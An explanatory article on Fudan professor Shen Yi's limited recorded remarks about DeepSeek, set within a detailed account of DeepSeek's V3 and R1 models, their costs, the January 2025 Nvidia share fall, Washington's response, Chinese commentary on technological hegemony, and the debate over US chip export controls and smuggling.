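# Shen Yi on DeepSeek and US leadership in AI

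## DeepSeek's releases and the American reaction

Shen Yi (沈逸) is a professor of international politics at Fudan University in Shanghai who comments on technology and security. In early 2025 he discussed DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose cheap and openly released models had just unsettled US markets and politicians. The wider debate about US export controls, open release and the balance between American and Chinese AI grew out of events between December 2024 and the end of January 2025.

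DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, founder of the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer. Charles Mok writes in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that Liang had been accumulating Nvidia chips by the thousand since 2021. Such chips supply compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model, usually counted in chips or chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so DeepSeek had to work with fewer and weaker chips than its American rivals.

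### The two models

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. It competed with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on DeepSeek's own tests it beat both in mathematics but trailed them in recall of facts. *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, attributes the model's low cost to several efficiency gains rather than a single breakthrough. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it divides them among many smaller networks and uses only 37 billion for any one token (a word or piece of a word). It stores many values in eight bits, where developers usually use 16 or 32. DeepSeek's engineers also compressed the data that the model keeps in memory as a text grows longer, and they reworked the communication between chips, which often limits training more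 than processing power does.

V3 caused little stir outside the field. Other companies had already released free models that came near the best without reaching them.

DeepSeek-R1, which followed on 20 January 2025, was a different matter. R1 is a reasoning model: it generates a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI had introduced the approach with its o1 model in September 2024 and had published few details of how o1 worked. DeepSeek published its method. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a process that starts from the base version of V3 and uses reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for correct results. For each question the model generates 16 answers. Simple rules check each one, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against test cases. The training program then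 scores every answer relative to its group:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to write out a model solution. With this method alone, an experimental version called R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and tended to mix English and Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek added about 800,000 worked examples and a further round of reinforcement learning.

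The results that Guo and colleagues report for the finished model look like this:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, %) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics, %) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair, %) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
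| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing, %) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (recall of facts, %) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and nearly matched it in competitive programming, but was clearly behind in factual recall and code editing. DeepSeek took the o1 figures from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so the two models were not tested together under the same conditions. Votes on Chatbot Arena, an outside site where users choose between two anonymous answers, also suggested that the models were close. After an adjustment for style, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model on 24 January.

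R1 was described as level with OpenAI's o1, but early reports already put o1's successor, o3, well ahead, as Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) noted in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, an exchange between the two Carnegie Endowment analysts. Sheehan was struck that DeepSeek had a first version of R1 only a couple of months after o1 appeared, a much shorter lag than Chinese companies had managed in earlier years.

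DeepSeek also released R1 as an open-weight model, which means that anyone may download its parameters (the "weights") for free and run it on their own machines. The MIT licence allows people to modify and resell it too. Many writers call such models open source, although a company can publish the weights and still keep its training data and code private. Because the weights were public, other companies could host R1 themselves. Within days, Mok reports, the American search company Perplexity offered it to users from servers in the United States and Europe, beyond the reach of DeepSeek and Chinese data law.

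DeepSeek's free model, R1, is too large to run on a laptop. It has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, made the widespread claim that R1 was small enough to run on a laptop, but this is true only of the smaller models DeepSeek released alongside it. DeepSeek made those by training existing Chinese and American open-weight models on data it had prepared for R1, and the smallest has 1.5 billion parameters.

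### What the $5.6 million covers

The most widely repeated figure was the training cost of $5.576 million, which comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted 2.788 million chip-hours, made up of 2.664 million for the main training run, 119,000 for extending the length of text that the model can handle, and 5,000 for the final tuning. It multiplied this total by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour for the H800, a chip that Nvidia had built to comply with the 2022 export controls. The numbers are consistent with the hardware DeepSeek described, since the main run would take about 1,300 hours, or 54 days, on 2,048 chips.

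The $5.6 million is the notional rent for one successful run. DeepSeek stated in the same passage that the figure left out earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design and data. As Winter-Levy pointed out, it also leaves out the purchase of the chips, the data centres and the salaries of a large technical team. Less obviously, DeepSeek used outputs from an R1-series model in the final tuning of V3, and the 5,000 chip-hours reported for that stage are far too few to include making that model.

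Nobody outside the company knows the full cost. Mok cites an estimate by unnamed experts, first reported by Reuters, that the chips used in the earlier stages of development could have cost more than $1 billion. This doesn't contradict the $5.6 million figure, because a company can use the same chips for years and for many models. A more serious challenge came from people who doubted the reported chip-hours. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on television that DeepSeek had secret access to 50,000 of Nvidia's better H100 chips. Wang offered no proof, and Mok found no substantive evidence against DeepSeek's account.

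A fair comparison calculates Meta's costs the same way as DeepSeek's. Understanding AI cites an industry estimate of around 30 million chip-hours for the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which is also open-weight and arguably no better than V3. At $2 an hour, that is $60 million, roughly ten times DeepSeek's figure. This was a remarkable engineering achievement, but the difference is far smaller than the one readers saw when newspapers compared $5.6 million with the many billions that American companies were spending on data centres.

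The $5.6 million was for V3, though many people took it to be the cost of R1. DeepSeek gave no figure for R1 until a later version of its paper, in which Guo and colleagues list 147,000 H800 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and preparing training examples took 5,000. Since R1 starts from the base version of V3, the two costs should be added, for a total of about $5.9 million. The R1 figure is also narrow, since it covers only H800 chips and leaves out DeepSeek's earlier trial of the method on a smaller model with older A100 chips.

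### The market fall of 27 January

Excitement about R1 stayed among specialists for most of a week after its release, then reached the public over the weekend of 25 and 26 January. More than a million people downloaded DeepSeek's free app, which overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's download chart in the United States and led the chart in 51 other countries.

On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Beatrice Nolan of Fortune called it the worst single-day rout on record and put the loss across US stocks at $1 trillion. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fell 12%, and Nvidia's competitor AMD fell 6%.

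The usual explanation is that Nvidia's price reflected a belief that leading models would need ever more of its best chips, but DeepSeek had apparently built one with a small number of inferior chips. If demand for AI stays the same and each model needs less compute, chipmakers will sell less than investors had expected. The week before, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle had announced Stargate, a plan to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on computing infrastructure, and DeepSeek's result raised the possibility that the industry was overbuilding.

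The weak step in that reasoning is its assumption about demand. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded the same day by citing the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. If each answer takes 90% less compute and people ask for twenty times as many answers, total compute use doubles. Reasoning models strengthen the argument because they give better answers when they generate more intermediate steps, and every step uses compute. In January 2025 it was unclear whether demand would grow that much, and Sheehan called the long-term effect "deeply uncertain".

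Understanding AI doubted that DeepSeek had caused the fall at all. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, so its success was not obviously bad news for Nvidia, and R1 had been public for a week before the shares fell. The newsletter suggested that traders had instead heard about President Trump's plan for tariffs on chips from Taiwan, which he announced later that Monday. Nvidia and TSMC shares did not drop again after the announcement, which is what one would expect if traders already knew about the plan. The newsletter conceded that it could not prove this explanation.

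Some of the share-price movements do not fit the tariff theory well. AMD also buys its chips from TSMC, so a tariff would have hurt it too, but its shares fell only about a third as much as Nvidia's. Nvidia's shares then rose about 9% on the Tuesday, when the tariff plan was public. The app reached the top of the chart only on the weekend before the fall, which helps explain the week's delay. DeepSeek remains the more likely trigger, though share prices alone cannot establish why traders sold.

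After Tuesday's rebound, Nvidia was still some 10% below its price before the weekend. The crash has since become a standard comparison for bad days in AI stocks. When Nvidia fell 9.26% in a day in November 2026, *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock* (Sen, 2026) compared the drop with the DeepSeek crash, and *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) judged the five-day loss worse than that crash.

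### The response in Washington

On the evening of the crash, Trump told House Republicans near Miami that the release of DeepSeek should be "a wake-up call for our industries". The phrase made headlines, but The Hill reported that he also thought cheaper methods could be "very much a positive development", since American companies might reach the same results without "spending billions and billions". American executives also took the news as a reason to compete harder. OpenAI's Sam Altman called R1 impressive and promised to bring some releases forward.

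Others in Washington saw DeepSeek as a threat. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that officials were looking into the national security implications, according to WFIN's *DeepSeek fallout*. The chief administrative officer of the House of Representatives told congressional offices not to use DeepSeek for official work. MeriTalk reported that the leaders of the House Select Committee on China wrote to the national security adviser on 29 January, asking for restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip. Export controls did not yet cover the chip, and the leaders wrote that DeepSeek relied on it. DeepSeek was also accused of taking American technology, chiefly by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Guo and colleagues deny that DeepSeek deliberately distilled OpenAI's models when it trained the base version of V3.

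The most drastic proposal came the same day from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. Senator Hawley's office (2025), in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, presented his bill as a response to DeepSeek that would ban trade in AI technology with China, joint research, and American investment in Chinese AI. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* covers any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and would forbid importing it from China or exporting it there, starting 180 days after becoming law. Americans could not do AI research in China or with any Chinese university, laboratory or company. A company that broke the research ban could be fined up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million.

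The bill's trade bans would carry the criminal penalties of an existing export control law, which the Latin Times reported as up to 20 years in prison or $1 million in fines. These penalties would apply only to wilful violations. Still, on a plain reading, an American programmer who knowingly downloaded R1's weights after the ban took effect would be importing Chinese AI technology. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the bill would stifle American innovation and damage the technical lead it was meant to protect.

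Hawley's bill has had no legal effect. The Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee on the day he introduced it. In July 2026 LegiScan's *Bill Texts* page still showed it there, with no amendments and Hawley as its only sponsor.

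## What Shen Yi said about DeepSeek

CGTN's *Expert* (2025), a video interview with Shen Yi, appeared on 1 February 2025, three days after Senator Hawley introduced his bill. Its full headline was "Expert: DeepSeek breaks technological hegemony". CGTN is a Chinese state channel for foreign audiences. An Indian news site had paraphrased Shen in a single sentence a few days earlier. These are the only two items about DeepSeek that can be traced to him, and neither comes with a text in his own words. He may well have said more on Chinese platforms.

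### His post and outlets

Fudan University lists Shen as a professor in its Department of International Politics. His research fields are information technology and international security, information technology in media and diplomacy, and national strategy for information security. This background is more relevant to the political reaction to DeepSeek than to the quality of its models, though CGTN asked him about both.

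Shen discussed AI again in November 2025 as the guest on *China's $84 Billion AI Boom*, an episode of BreakThrough News' weekly programme on China, presented by Amanda Yee. They talked about how China uses AI to change its economy and plans to narrow the digital divide with the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). The programme's description does not mention DeepSeek.

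In August 2026 Fudan's news site carried an essay by Shen, *以共商共建共享作答时代之问*, on China's approach to global governance. It starts from a speech by Xi Jinping and defends the official idea of a "community with a shared future for mankind". Shen counts the governance of AI among the problems that no country can escape alone, and argues that policies which help one country at its neighbours' expense damage everyone's interests. The essay keeps close to government language, and its general remarks about cooperation can't supply what is missing from his 2025 comments on DeepSeek.

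### The CGTN interview

CGTN published the video with a three-sentence summary and no transcript. The summary describes DeepSeek's low cost and impressive performance, and mentions claims by some US officials that the software uses stolen American technology and data. It lists the model's competitiveness and the political reaction to it as topics for the conversation.

CGTN wrote the headline. The prefix "Expert:" attributes the idea to Shen, so he probably said something close to it. But editors routinely shorten an interview to its boldest claim, and CGTN might have used the same headline whether Shen said that DeepSeek could help to break a hegemony or that the hegemony was over.

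Another reason for caution is that the headline about broken hegemony suited what Chinese state media and a senior diplomat were saying about DeepSeek. CGTN is the international arm of China Central Television, which even the party-owned Global Times calls the state broadcaster. By the time of the interview, state media had quickly presented the private company as a national asset in the competition with the United States, according to The Korea Times' *China is right to celebrate DeepSeek success but AI race isn't over*. Global Times' *From Huawei, Tiktok, to Deepseek* (2025) reported that in the same week as the interview, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, said DeepSeek had shown technological containment to be futile.

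Shen may have been sincere, since a professor can agree with his government, but these circumstances make the headline poor evidence of how strongly he made the point or whether he added reservations. His apparent silence about DeepSeek's weaknesses is not informative either. Sana Hashmi, a fellow at the Taiwan-Asia Exchange Foundation, wrote in ThePrint's *DeepSeek is the dawn of a new world order, say the Chinese* (2025) that censorship on Chinese platforms extended to discussion of the model's limitations.

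### The paraphrase and what follows from it

Hashmi's article, a survey of Chinese reactions from late January 2025, also contains the only reported view that goes beyond a headline. She calls Shen an associate professor, while Fudan lists him as a professor, but the university and department match, so this is almost certainly the same man. She gives no source or date for his remark, which limits its value.

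In her paraphrase, Shen thought that DeepSeek's emergence could disrupt both the Chinese and the American technology industries by shifting market dynamics, which was critical for the advancement of AI. Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. DeepSeek's emergence shifts the dynamics of the market.
2. This shift could disrupt technology companies in China as well as in the United States.
3. The change is important for progress in AI.

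The paraphrase leaves out Shen's reasons for the first step. The obvious one is price, since a company that charges far less forces competitors to cut their prices or offer something better, but Hashmi does not attribute that reasoning to Shen. It is also unclear whether "critical" describes the disruption itself or only the change in the market.

This claim is much more modest than the one in CGTN's headline and can't support it alone. If DeepSeek disrupts Chinese and American companies alike, the balance between the two countries may not change. Concluding that American hegemony has broken requires a further premise, for instance that US power in AI depends on the market position of a few companies in a way that Chinese power does not. Shen may hold such a view, but neither item shows this.

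The evidence suggests that Shen saw a possible disruption to both the United States and China and, judging by the headline, some kind of blow to American dominance. Neither item records his views on DeepSeek's open-source strategy or on export controls, and CGTN did not list export controls among the interview topics. Other Chinese commentators argued in the same weeks that the controls had failed and that open release weakened the United States. Neither argument appears in anything traceable to Shen, though it is easy to credit him with both.

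### What "technological hegemony" means

In Chinese commentary, technological hegemony (技术霸权) means technological dominance that lets one country set the terms on which others may use technology. The term is pejorative, and Chinese diplomats have long used *baquan* (hegemony) to criticise American power.

Shen's own definition is not on record, but other academics have described how they think the hegemony works. In *DeepSeek助力“全球南方”强化“数智主权”*, a commentary for the newspaper Huanqiu on DeepSeek and the Global South, Shi Anbin and Zheng En write that the United States and other Western countries control high-end chips and cloud computing. Poorer countries depend on them for both processing power and algorithms, which lets Washington use export controls and embargoes to slow other countries' development. Shi and Zheng believe that a country that relies on such blockades to keep its hegemony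 will usually lose to open innovation elsewhere.

On this account, hegemony is more than being ahead. A country with the best models might have little hegemony if everyone else could get an adequate substitute. It might also lose its lead in models but still control the chips they run on.

Writers at Fudan and elsewhere often describe the same position as a monopoly. In *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思*, an essay on AI's breakthroughs and risks, the Fudan philosopher Wang Xingfu (2025) attributes American control over the direction of AI to an early start and plentiful capital. Wang writes that DeepSeek's performance and free release seemed to cast doubt on that monopoly and on the profits investors expected from it. The computer scientist Li Guojie went further in Xinmin Weekly (2025), calling DeepSeek the first case in modern times of China challenging Western hegemony in a core technology through disruptive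 innovation, whereas earlier challenges had relied on scale.

In *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, Lu analysed an essay from the journal Beijing Cultural Review that contrasted DeepSeek with an American technology monopoly. Jeffrey Ding, whose newsletter ChinAI published the analysis, considered the journal an influential platform for Chinese liberal intellectuals but found some of the essay's comparisons "overly crude".

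CGTN's headline could therefore mean that a Chinese company has produced a model good enough that other countries no longer have to rely on American ones. It could also mean, more strongly, that the United States can no longer set the terms for AI at all, but that is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's own report that it trained V3 on Nvidia chips.

### Shen among other Chinese commentators

Several of Shen's contemporaries made much fuller arguments, and they disagreed about how much had changed. Hashmi quotes another Fudan academic, Liu Dian, who thought DeepSeek was "fundamentally rewriting the game" and that declining American dominance pointed to a new world order. Her paraphrase of Shen in the same article is far milder.

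Among Shen's colleagues, Yao Xu of the Fudan Development Institute, a think tank at the university, came closest to CGTN's headline. Yao (2025), in *How China Propels Global AI Innovation*, credited DeepSeek's success to local talent and an open-source strategy, which allowed strong performance with limited computing power. Yao concluded that this "breaks the logic of computing power monopoly". That logic seems to be that American companies will control the best AI because it requires enormous amounts of compute and they control most of the compute. DeepSeek's efficiency undermines the premise that the best AI requires so much compute, but American companies still have their chips and can adopt the same methods.

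Yao also saw a multipolar competition emerging, with China and the United States in front and many other countries taking part. By May, Yao was more concerned about those other countries, warning in Fudan University's *Prof. YAO Xu on Global AI Dynamics and China's Strategic Position* (2025) that they had only a few years to act before the two leaders' dominance solidified. The concern remained in October 2026, when Yao (2026) noted in *当鸿沟不断拉大，普惠如何实现*, an article on the widening AI divide, that 2.2 billion people had no internet access, and called for infrastructure, shared technical resources and training.

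Qi Dapeng, a professor at the National Defense University of China's army, was more confident about a multipolar world. In *DeepSeek*, a commentary published in Singapore that March, Qi (2025) argued that American companies had protected a monopoly with money, huge datasets and Nvidia's control of high-end chips, and that DeepSeek had overcome these barriers with a $5.58 million model trained on mid-range hardware. Qi added that countries from India to Brazil could build on the models because they were open, and that American attempts at containment would isolate the United States and spur Chinese innovation.

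Qi's argument relies on the $5.58 million figure, which covers only one training run. The forecast at the end is even weaker. Qi asked Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, how world AI would develop, and it predicted a contest between two powers. It described a multipolar world only after Qi asked it to suppose that China put cooperation with most countries ahead of confronting the United States, so the second answer largely restates the assumption in the question.

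Xiong Jie and Sérgio Amadeu gave a more careful account of what open source can do. Their column for the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), *DeepSeek为什么要开源?* ("Why did DeepSeek choose open source?"), treats leadership in AI as a source of political power as well as profit, because the leader can shape international standards and steer the technology towards its own social aims. In their view, open models spread that power, because a small company or a poorer country can use DeepSeek's work to train a "sovereign AI" without handing its data to a large technology company.

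But Xiong and Amadeu also insisted that open source does not supply the computers needed to train and run a model. They rejected the idea that Nvidia's fall marked the end of American leadership and expected advanced chips to remain essential as models grew. The United States, they wrote, keeps its hegemony in semiconductors through its chip designers, subsidies, export controls and alliances. They still thought it only a matter of time before China caught up, partly because physical limits will eventually stop chips from shrinking further. Those limits are a reason to expect the leader to slow down, but they don't show when, or whether, China will master the manufacturing methods it lacks.

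Zheng Yongnian, dean of public policy at the Shenzhen campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and a prominent adviser to Beijing, was the most sceptical of these commentators. In late February 2025, according to The Korea Times, Zheng called DeepSeek a milestone but said the United States still led overall. He said China still could not make the most advanced chips. It had plenty of data, he said, but its relatively closed internet cut that data off from the rest of the world, and companies, government departments and regions struggled to combine their data. Zheng warned that excessive nationalism would harm China in the harder competition to come.

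Zheng's remedies were for China to relax its regulation of AI, which was driving talent abroad, and to make open source a national policy. Many Chinese companies had built on Western open-source software and then closed their own products, which he thought would hold back their technical progress. In a later piece, presented in English by Sinification's *Sinicising AI*, he argued that DeepSeek produces knowledge in the same way as ChatGPT, and that Chinese AI will slide into Western values unless China's social sciences develop their own knowledge systems. On that view, a Chinese model can match an American one without ending American intellectual influence.

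Others considered what Washington might do next. In *摆脱“输赢视角”,共促AI发展*, a February 2025 Huanqiu commentary against treating AI as a contest with winners and losers, Zhao Minghao welcomed the breakthrough but warned readers not to underestimate the chance of heavier American pressure on Chinese AI. Eighteen months later, Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies, discussed China's difficulties in the AI race in a Guancha interview, *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026). She accepted that Chinese models still trailed the best American ones. But she thought further restrictions could backfire, because Chinese companies might stop chasing America's closed models and compete instead to build the open-source ecosystem that the rest of the world uses.

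## Whether DeepSeek showed the limits of export controls

Cai's warning that restrictions could backfire was not new. In the week of the market crash, American analysts had argued that DeepSeek exposed the limits of export controls. Shen Yi does not discuss this subject in the remarks that could be traced.

The controls are meant to limit Chinese companies' compute by reducing the number of advanced chips China can buy. With less compute, the companies can run fewer experiments and train only smaller models, so their models should be weaker or arrive later. They also have fewer chips left for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' questions. China could avoid these limits by making its own chips, so the United States and its allies also restrict the machines and the advanced memory that chipmakers need. The controls could work as intended even if China still produces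 a good model some months late.

### The H800 and the two rules

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The rule stopped sales to China of Nvidia's A100, then its best chip, and of the upcoming H100. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen explains why the rule fell short. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one limit while exceeding the other. But Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips to switch off defective parts after manufacture. It blew fuses on the A100 to slow the connections, left the processing power alone, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, based on the H100, needed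 only minor re-engineering.

Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, yet it did not ban the A800 and H800 until October 2023. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year between the rules. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would be less than 2% of the H800s bought that year.

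### The argument from scarcity

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the crash, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. American engineers with plentiful compute had little reason to economise, while Chinese engineers could not solve problems by adding more chips and had to find cleverer methods. Once China made its own leading chips, which Brookings considered inevitable, it would have both the hardware and the better methods.

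V3 uses one such method, a "mixture of experts" made up of many smaller networks. For each token, a small routing network scores the experts and sends the token to only a few of them. As a result, V3 does roughly one eighteenth of the arithmetic that an undivided model of the same size would need. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, so different experts come to specialise.

The drawback is that the experts sit on different chips, so data must constantly travel between them, and the H800's weakness was its slow connections. Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips through its CUDA software, which hides much of what happens inside the chip. DeepSeek's engineers wrote some instructions in PTX, a lower-level language that gave them finer control over how the chips handled the experts and used memory. CSIS calls this approach extremely difficult and rarely attempted.

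These methods fit the H800 so closely that chip scarcity must have had some influence, and Allen concedes this. He disputes that scarcity made Chinese AI better than it would otherwise have been. Every leading AI company was already trying to save compute, since compute is its largest expense. DeepSeek's gains were in line with that existing trend. Its parent, High-Flyer, had worked on fast, efficient computing for its trading business before any controls existed. On this view, the controls affected which savings DeepSeek looked for, but it would have looked for savings anyway.

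### The case that the controls acted late

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought the controls hurt. In July 2024 he said that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the bans on advanced chips. He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Liang had an interest in getting more chips, but he said this months before DeepSeek became famous, when he had little reason to help defend American policy.

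*What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary by Huw Roberts for the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that DeepSeek obtained its H800s before the October 2023 ban. V3 therefore tested the weaker 2022 rule. A company keeps its old chips after a ban, so the ban hurts it mainly when competitors move to newer ones. By early 2025 Elon Musk's xAI was running a cluster of 200,000 H100s, about a hundred times as many chips as DeepSeek reported using for V3.

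Efficiency alone doesn't close a gap in the number of chips, since American companies began adopting DeepSeek's methods too. If two companies use a method that doubles what each chip can do, the one with ten times as many chips can still do ten times as much. Allen also points out that Nvidia could not make enough chips for all its customers after 2022, so the chips it didn't sell to China went mostly to American buyers.

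The shortage may also have affected DeepSeek's service. When millions of people tried the app in January 2025, it suffered outages and stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks. Allen thinks the company ran out of computing capacity, which is plausible given the sudden demand, but he offers no direct evidence.

His boldest suggestion is that China might already have been ahead in AI without the controls. This is speculation, since nobody can observe a China that had free access to chips. His argument that the controls take time to work is also rather convenient, because it can excuse any early disappointment. But by December 2026 more than three years had passed since the H800 ban, so that argument can be checked.

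### What hardware DeepSeek used

All of this assumes that DeepSeek told the truth about its chips. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) found no technical evidence that it had evaded the controls. The paper calculated that DeepSeek's training methods could produce the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s, but could not confirm that the company had used those chips, because no one can tell from a finished model which hardware produced it. Testing the claim properly would mean buying the same chips, rebuilding DeepSeek's software and trying to reproduce a training speedup of about 45 times. The paper recommended looking instead for indirect signs such as power consumption and staffing.

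The PTX work is some further evidence in DeepSeek's favour, though only for V3, since a company with unrestricted H100s would have had less reason to work around slow connections. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. That total matches Alexandr Wang's claim about secret H100s, but SemiAnalysis counted only 10,000 of the chips as H100s. The rest were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China at different times. If the estimate is right, DeepSeek had some banned chips but could still have trained V3 without them.

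### Policy and smuggling since 2025

After the H800 ban, Nvidia designed the H20 for China. It had about 15% of the processing power of the H200, Nvidia's improved H100, but enough memory bandwidth to be very good at inference. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 1.5 million of them. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 and would refuse applications by default, according to *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. But a year later Nvidia was preparing to export the much stronger H200, though ChinaTalk described the orders as stuck in "regulatory limbo".

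Chinese companies also rented chips in other countries. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a company that could not legally buy a chip could still rent time on one abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule against this. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) says the rule covers data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, which include China. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which relays CNN, says it covers data centres serving companies from those countries. The second description fits better with the rule's stated aim of stopping companies based in those countries from training models on American chips. The rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and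 Brazil, where officials saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on.

Nvidia had already begun to restrict rentals itself. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* a 51% non-Chinese quota for Nvidia's partners and a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300 chips. High black-market prices suggest that smuggling continues, but also that buyers find chips scarce.

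The evidence for smuggling at a national level is now strong. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of its findings, that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. SemiAnalysis went further in December 2026, writing in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China.

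Nanos and his colleagues draw their public evidence from trade records. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Part of the gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them, so only China counts a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia as trade between the two. The category also includes ordinary servers. But they calculate an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit for the Malaysian and Indonesian trade, which is hard to explain without AI servers. The records do not identify the final buyers, so they can't show whether DeepSeek was one of them.

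### The compute gap

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute differ mainly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leaves out smuggled and rented chips, while ChinaTalk tries to include both.

| Estimate | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Leading chips bought officially by Chinese companies | Just over 5%, and falling |
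| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips that ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | About 10%, against 72% for the United States |
| ChinaTalk | All chips in China, plus those its companies rent abroad | 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 14% |

ChinaTalk estimates that China's total compute is likely between 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100-equivalents. Chinese-made chips supply about 900,000, legal imports 460,000, smuggling 450,000 and rental abroad a little over one million. By these estimates, more than half of China's compute comes from smuggling or rental. That is a serious weakness in the controls, but China remains far behind the United States even when smuggled and rented chips are counted.

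Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026), a leaked, machine-made transcript that circulated on WeChat, attributes to Liang a talk to investors in May 2026 about DeepSeek's plans. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Huxiu's summary puts DeepSeek's compute at about 20,000 H100-class chips, about a tenth of what the American leaders have. Elsewhere the summary gives the same number for all of China, which cannot be right if the other estimates are even roughly correct.

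### Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's own

China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei makes the 910C by packaging two of its 910B chips together. DeepSeek reportedly found that the 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance in inference but was inadequate for training. Huawei's software also crashed often, as MERICS notes, and developers were reluctant to rewrite programs they had built for CUDA.

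Manufacturing is a harder problem. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that its foreign competitors use to print the finest circuits. CSIS's sources said only about 20% of the Ascend chips it made for Huawei fully worked. They also said Huawei had used shell companies to get more than two million 910B chips from TSMC in Taiwan, in breach of the controls. Advanced memory is scarce too, though Huawei had time to stockpile it because news of a planned American ban leaked in August 2024 and the ban didn't take effect until December.

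DeepSeek has nevertheless moved towards Huawei. It released DeepSeek-V4 in April 2026 with support for Ascend chips. James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that in June a Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train, or further refine, an existing DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Post-training can be a small part of the work, and for V3 it took less than 0.2% of the chip-hours. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, accordingly described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but still struggling with training.

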